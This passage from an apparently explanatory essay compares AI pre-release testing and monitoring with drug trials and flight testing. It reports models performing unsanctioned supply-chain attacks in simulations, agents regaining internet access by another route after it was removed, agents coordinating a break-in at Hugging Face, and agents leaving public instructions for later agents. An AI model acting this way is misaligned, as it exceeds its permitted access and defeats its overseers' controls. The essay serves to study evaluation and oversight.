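With a ratio below 1, testers can at least check the next model for the same fault. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra and published the results almost eight weeks after disclosing its own incident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so learning of the problem in time had not been enough to fix it. Anthropic had more success. In a simulated copy of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos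 5.1.

Some of the evidence against Mythos 5 may have existed before its release. Anthropic's pre-release assessment rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests before release, so it probably already had the transcript of the PyPI incident.

### Where the comparison with drugs and aircraft holds

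A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users who come and go, unlike a drug trial's cohort of known size, so the delay in noticing harm matters more than the delay before it first occurs. Suppose that a model seriously harms one user in a million and that only 1% of those cases appear in the first week. With 500 million users, five cases would appear that week on average, and the formula for a clean result gives less than a 1% chance of none. A cohort of three would almost certainly show no cases, however long it was watched. At the chatbot's scale, even a slow and rare harm starts almost at once, but the first few cases are scattered among 500 million people whom nobody is examining.

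Drug trials can also compare people who took the drug with people who took a placebo. Chatbot users have no natural control group, because people who avoid chatbots differ from them in age, work and much else. Developers could create one by randomly giving a new version to some users and withholding it from others for several months. They already run A/B tests, but mostly short ones. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people that compared different ways of talking to ChatGPT. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare users with non-users. It was also short compared with the seven months for which Raine had used ChatGPT.

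People adapt to AI in ways that a patient's liver does not adapt to a drug. Doctors may pay less attention once a tool marks growths for them, and criminals learn what a model can do. AI agents also adapt, which engineers do not expect of a wing they have stiffened to prevent flutter. When OpenAI removed internet access from some agents, the agents found another route the same day.

Sentinel dosing also works less well for harms that need many participants. The break-in at Hugging Face depended on agents sharing discoveries through the software store, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. A single agent working on an easy task would probably have shown none of this. In AISI's tests, too, one agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used.

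The comparison with flight testing works best for early warnings. Damping can fall before a wing breaks, and early signs also preceded both of OpenAI's failures. Some testers found GPT-4o slightly off, and agents left notes in May. Flight testers have a measured limit, and anyone watching can call off the test, but OpenAI had no agreed level at which such signs would stop a release or a training run. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

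AI developers have much better records to search than drug researchers, who can reanalyse only the samples they happened to keep. A hosted model leaves a transcript of everything it wrote, so Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts within weeks for a fault that nobody had thought of when the tests took place. But transcripts don't show what happens outside the conversation, such as whether a user later harmed themselves or a doctor lost a skill. Developers also have no transcripts from people who run published weights on their own computers.

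Developers can also withdraw a hosted model faster than a drug maker can recall a drug. OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o for free users within four days of the update. But users may resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Withdrawal also does not stop harm already under way, as with the fialuridine patients who fell ill after they had stopped taking the drug. A doctor who had become worse at spotting adenomas would still need practice to recover the skill after the clinic switched the tool off.
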